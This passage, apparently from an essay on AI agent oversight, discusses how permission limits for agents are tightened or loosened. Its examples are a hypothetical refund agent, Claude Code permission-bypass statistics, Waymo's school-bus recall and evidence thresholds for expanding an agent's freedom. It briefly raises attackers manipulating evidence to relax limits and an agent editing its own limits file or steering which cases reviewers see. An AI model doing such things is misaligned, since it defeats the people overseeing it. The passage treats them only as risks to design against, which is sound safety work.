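Marín and Chaudhary propose a strict version. In their design, each check can restrict the decision of the previous one but never relax it. If *u* is the agent's current degree of freedom, the automatic controller may choose only from

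$$\{u' \le u\} \cup \{\text{STOP}\}$$

The controller can therefore only keep the current setting, tighten it or stop the agent. This restriction is mainly for security, since an attacker who can influence the evidence could otherwise induce the system to relax its limits. The proof that the controller always has a permitted move relies on the option to stop. The paper leaves for later testing the hypothesis that tightening alone can keep an agent both safe and running.

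A system that only tightens its limits will eventually stop doing useful work, because monitors raise false alarms. Suppose the shop has ten monitors, each giving a false alarm on 1 percent of days, and every alarm lowers the cap by $20. A false alarm will occur about every ten days, so the cap will fall from $100 to zero in about seven weeks even if nothing is wrong.

Tightening can also reinforce itself. Marín and Chaudhary describe a loop in which a system sets a strict threshold for a group because it has little data about them. The threshold blocks more of the group's members, the system counts those blocks as anomalies, and the anomalies seem to justify the threshold. At the shop, this could happen to customers with new accounts. Someone could also deliberately disrupt the shop by submitting hundreds of suspicious claims until automatic tightening stops the agent from paying refunds.

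The shop can avoid most of this by separating its approved limit from temporary restrictions. Software may impose a temporary limit below the approved one at any time. A named employee then has two working days to find out why, and either restores the approved limit or lowers it. Only a proposal to raise the approved limit needs the fuller evidence described below. The agent may suggest a change, but it must not choose which cases the employee sees or be able to edit the file that contains its limits. Restrictions should apply only to new tickets, so that a customer whose order the agent has just cancelled still gets her refund.

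### How permissions grow in practice

Users of coding agents have loosened their limits quickly. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5 percent of active command-line users of Claude Code had written at least one rule that let some shell commands run without approval. That share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Twenty-five percent of interactive sessions started in a mode that bypasses permission checks.

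Many of the rules were very broad. Five percent of users allowed any shell command, and another 43 percent allowed an interpreter, a program such as Python that runs other programs. Anthropic considers the two essentially equivalent. If both figures are shares of all active users, as the wording suggests, almost everyone who wrote a rule wrote one that allows nearly anything.

Suppose a developer gets tired of approving the same test script and allows every command that starts with "python", despite having evidence about only that script. A month later, the agent writes a Python program that deletes old files, and the rule lets it run without approval. The rule stays in the settings file until somebody removes it, and the developer has little reason to check.

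These figures are good evidence that a written limit can stay the same while its users remove most of its effect. They don't measure harm, because some developers work in disposable sandboxes, where skipping the checks is reasonable. Anthropic also published them to support its decision to make auto mode the default. The figures are a reason not to make limits stricter without considering convenience. According to Anthropic, the payroll company Gusto adopted auto mode because constant permission requests were pushing its engineers towards bypassing the checks entirely.

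While auto mode is on, it ignores the broadest rules and sends the commands they cover to the classifier. It keeps those rules, however, so a developer who leaves auto mode to run one blocked command brings them all back at once.

### Waymo and school buses

Tightening a limit can also fail to solve the problem. On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta stopped for a school bus and then drove around it, near children who were getting off. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October. In *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), NHTSA noted that Waymo's system was driving about two million miles a week and considered it highly likely that similar incidents had already happened.

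Waymo explained the cause in a recall filing of 10 December, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its cars are supposed to wait while a school bus has its red lights flashing or its stop arm out, but they are also designed not to block priority vehicles, including school buses. The second feature had caused no such trouble until a software release of 20 August changed how the cars predict what other road users will do. After the release, the software in some cars classified them as blocking the bus, and they drove on.

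Waymo changed the software so that getting out of the way no longer took priority over waiting. It updated all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November. It reported no collisions and linked 12 traffic citations to the defect.

Violations continued in Austin, Texas, where the school district, Austin ISD, complained of five violations after Waymo wrote on 5 November that software updates were in place. Waymo was still installing the new version at that time. Community Impact's *Waymo recalls software after self driving cars pass Austin ISD school buses* (2025) reported a further citation on 1 December, two weeks after Waymo told the district the problem was fixed. By mid-January the district had counted 24 violations, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*.

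At least one later incident had a different immediate cause. According to the NTSB's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus on 12 January 2026 and asked a remote worker whether the bus had active signals. The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles also passed the bus. Changing the car's priorities would not correct a remote worker's wrong answer.

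On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, RQ26006, into 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that the agency will assess whether the remedy was adequate and what caused the later incidents. NHTSA states in its filing that most of the incidents it had identified came after 17 November 2025, when Waymo completed the remedy. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) reports that the agency is keeping the total confidential. The query is not a finding that the remedy failed. Waymo replied that it had significantly improved how its vehicles behave around school buses and had "received no citations since March".

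Both statements may be true, since most of the later incidents could have happened between November and March. But a citation requires somebody to record the violation and issue a ticket, and schools close for the summer, so a period without citations is weaker evidence than a period without violations would be.

The agency's statement also does not show that the remedy had no effect. The faulty release was in wide use for about nine weeks before Waymo finished replacing it, and the query opened about 50 weeks later. With 10 incidents in the first period and 15 in the second, a majority would have come after the remedy even though the weekly rate had fallen by 73 percent. A fair comparison would need the number of violations per thousand stopped school buses that the cars encountered, which nobody can calculate from the published figures.

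Waymo could also have restricted its service until it had such evidence. Austin ISD had demanded that Waymo keep its cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 in the morning and again in the afternoon. Waymo declined because it believed its fixes were sufficient, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). The January incident happened at 7:55 a.m., so a pause in those hours would have prevented it whether the software or the remote worker was at fault, though morning passengers would have had to travel another way. In 2026, Waymo did narrow its operations first, after its cars had entered a flooded road and freeway construction zones.

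### How much evidence a looser limit needs

Suppose an agent completes *n* independent actions without a serious failure. If its true failure rate is *p*, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of *p* for which this chance is only 5 percent:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad \Rightarrow \quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

After 30 clean days the refund agent has taken 60,000 actions, so the shop can be 95 percent confident only that serious failures are rarer than 1 in 20,000. To support a rate of 1 in 100,000, it needs 300,000 clean actions, which take 150 days. A single failure makes the wait much longer:

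| Serious failures during the count | Actions needed to support 1 in 100,000 | Days at 2,000 actions a day |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300,000 | 150 |
| 1 | about 474,000 | 237 |
| 2 | about 630,000 | 315 |

Even these figures are optimistic. Only about 200 of the agent's daily actions are refunds, and answering a question about delivery times is no evidence that the agent pays refunds safely. To support a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 for refunds alone, the shop would need 1,500 days, or more than four years. The formula also assumes the shop finds out about every failure. If it discovers only half of them, it needs twice as many actions.

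Correlated errors make a clean record weaker evidence. Suppose similar tickets come in groups of 50, and the agent gets either all or none of a group wrong. Then 300,000 clean actions amount to only 6,000 independent trials and support an error rate of 1 in 2,000. Supporting a rate of 1 in 100,000 would take about 20 years.

A shop therefore can't realistically use a clean record to justify loosening a limit on rare, severe harm. It has to make the harm smaller or reversible, for example by delaying changes to a customer's address until the customer confirms them.

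A short test can be enough when errors are common and inexpensive. Suppose the shop would accept the $150 cap if the agent paid wrongly on fewer than 5 percent of the newly permitted claims. The test described earlier, with no more than 16 errors in 500 claims, would be enough, and at 20 claims a day it would take 25 days.

The agent's record below $100 can't replace this test, because larger claims may come from different customers and involve different kinds of fraud. The shop can instead run the agent in "shadow mode", in which it records what it would pay while staff make the real decision. Staff shouldn't see the agent's answer first, because they may just agree with it. They should also inspect the returned goods, because staff and the agent can make the same mistake if both only read the ticket quickly.

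### Why a change restarts the count

The calculation assumes that *p* is constant. A new model has its own failure rate, so 150 clean days with the old model do not establish a bound for the new one. The same applies to new instructions, a new tool or a different mix of customers.

A change to one part of an agent can make a seemingly unrelated part fail. In its August release, Waymo altered how its cars predict other road users, and this made an older feature, designed to keep traffic moving, fail around school buses. Miles driven before the release were poor evidence of how that feature would behave afterwards.

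Earlier evidence is still useful for finding faults. The shop could run 10,000 old tickets through the new model in an afternoon. Finding no serious errors would support a serious-error rate of about 1 in 3,300 on similar tickets. But the test can't show how customers will respond to the new model's messages.

If the shop replaces its model every four months, no version will take more than about 240,000 actions, and the best bound the shop could reach for any version is 1 in 80,000. It could keep each model longer, but it would miss improvements, some of which may make the agent safer. A more practical response is to set limits that would be acceptable with an untested model, and to grant any extra freedom only to the version whose record justified it.

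### Expiry dates, triggers and staged expansion

An expiry date makes a permission lapse unless somebody renews it, and the stricter limit then returns. A coding agent's rule for Python might last until the end of the task, and the refund agent's $150 cap might last six months. Expiry dates suit permissions but are risky for restrictions, because forgetting to renew a restriction loosens the envelope. If a manager has to renew 40 permissions on the same Friday, they will start approving renewals automatically, so the shop should keep renewals few and require new evidence for each one.

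Some assumptions fail long before an expiry date. The shop should therefore write down what each limit depends on, along with an event that reopens the decision:

| Assumption | Trigger | Immediate response |
|---|---|---|
| The warehouse can pack 50 parcels a day | It packs fewer than 50 on any day with enough orders | The agent stops promising delivery dates |
| The courier delivers within two days | More than 5 percent of a week's parcels arrive late | The agent adds two days to new promises |
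| The payment tool reports amounts in dollars | The supplier updates the tool | Staff run test payments before the agent uses it |
| The agent runs the model that the shop tested | The version number changes | The cap returns to $100 and the count restarts |

Each trigger needs an owner and a data source that the agent can't edit. A list like this covers only the assumptions somebody noticed, so after each incident the shop should ask which unrecorded assumption failed and add it to the list.

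Staged expansion gives an agent new freedom in small steps. After the 25-day shadow test, the shop could let the agent pay a random quarter of the claims between $100 and $150, or about five a day. Staff would check every payment. Even if every payment were wrong, the shop would lose at most $750 a day. After 60 days, it would have about 300 real payments to examine before it let the agent pay all claims in that range.

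Random selection matters because a sample of easy claims would make the agent look better than it is. The small stage may still underestimate fraud, since thieves have less reason to exploit a $150 cap that applies to one claim in four. The shop therefore has to keep checking for fraud after the full expansion.

A stage must also last long enough for the failure to appear. Waymo installed its school-bus remedy in stages over 12 days. That schedule could reveal a fault that occurs every day but might easily miss one that depends on an unusual encounter with a bus. Anthropic made auto mode the default for individual and team plans first, and left it optional for large organisations to give their administrators time to review it. Such a stage gives people time to object, but it produces evidence about safety only if somebody compares the results.

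A log of exceptions shows how far practice has moved from the written limits. The shop should record every claim that staff approve above the cap, every bypassed check and every added rule, and the reason for each. If approvals above the cap grow from 20 to 60 a day, the cap may be too low, or staff may have become careless. The approvals alone don't show which, so the shop should investigate a random sample of them.

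Safety cases connect such records to the original decision. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In its safety case, the shop might argue that losses are acceptable because fraud is rare, payments are capped and staff catch most mistakes. *ACCESS* (2024), a method for engineering safety-critical systems, turns selected parts of such an argument into a form that software can check continuously against operating data. The software reports whether the argument is still valid but does not control the system. *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* uses the example of aircraft that taxi autonomously to show how engineers can revise a risk assessment as measurements come in.

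A continuously updated safety case is most useful when one measurement supports several limits. If an audit finds fraud at 8 percent, the shop can see at once which permissions relied on the old figure of 2 percent. But the safety case can be wrong in the same way as a dashboard, because a measurement may still appear to support the argument after its meaning has changed.

### The refund agent's envelope, redesigned

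The shop's original envelope consisted of a $100 cap on each refund and a score for tickets that customers did not reopen. The revised version makes one change for each of the five failures:

| Failure | Change | Cost | What it leaves uncovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification gap | No ticket may leave a customer more than $100 better off in cash, credit, vouchers or goods without approval | Staff must approve expensive replacements as well as large refunds | Harm other than lost money, such as disclosing an address |
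| Accumulation | The payment service enforces a $100 limit per order and rolling limits of $2,000 an hour and $20,000 a day | Honest customers wait when a product recall causes many claims | Small overpayments that stay below the totals |
| Distribution shift | If at least 6 of 100 audited refunds are fraudulent, new refunds wait for the returned goods until an employee reviews the rule | Staff investigate 100 refunds a month, and an alarm delays honest customers | Losses before the audit, and fraud that investigators can't recognise |
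| Boundary-hugging | The shop trains the agent to keep wrong payments below 4 percent of claims, although it could afford 5 | About five fewer resolved claims a day | A rise of more than a quarter in wrong payments |
| Outcome drift | Staff phone 30 randomly chosen customers a month, and the shop keeps the answers out of training | Staff time, and information that could have improved the agent | Small declines, since a fall in satisfaction from 95 to 90 percent has only an 18 percent chance of raising an alarm |

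The shop should test these changes together, because they can interfere. Suppose an audit finds too much fraud and new refunds start to wait for returned goods, which take two weeks to arrive. The payment service counts money reserved for unfinished payments towards the daily budget. At 200 refunds a day, averaging $60, the reserved money would reach the $20,000 budget on the second day, and the agent could accept no more claims until the first parcels came back. The shop can prevent this by giving delayed refunds a separate budget, but it would probably not discover the need for one in time unless it rehearsed the alarm.
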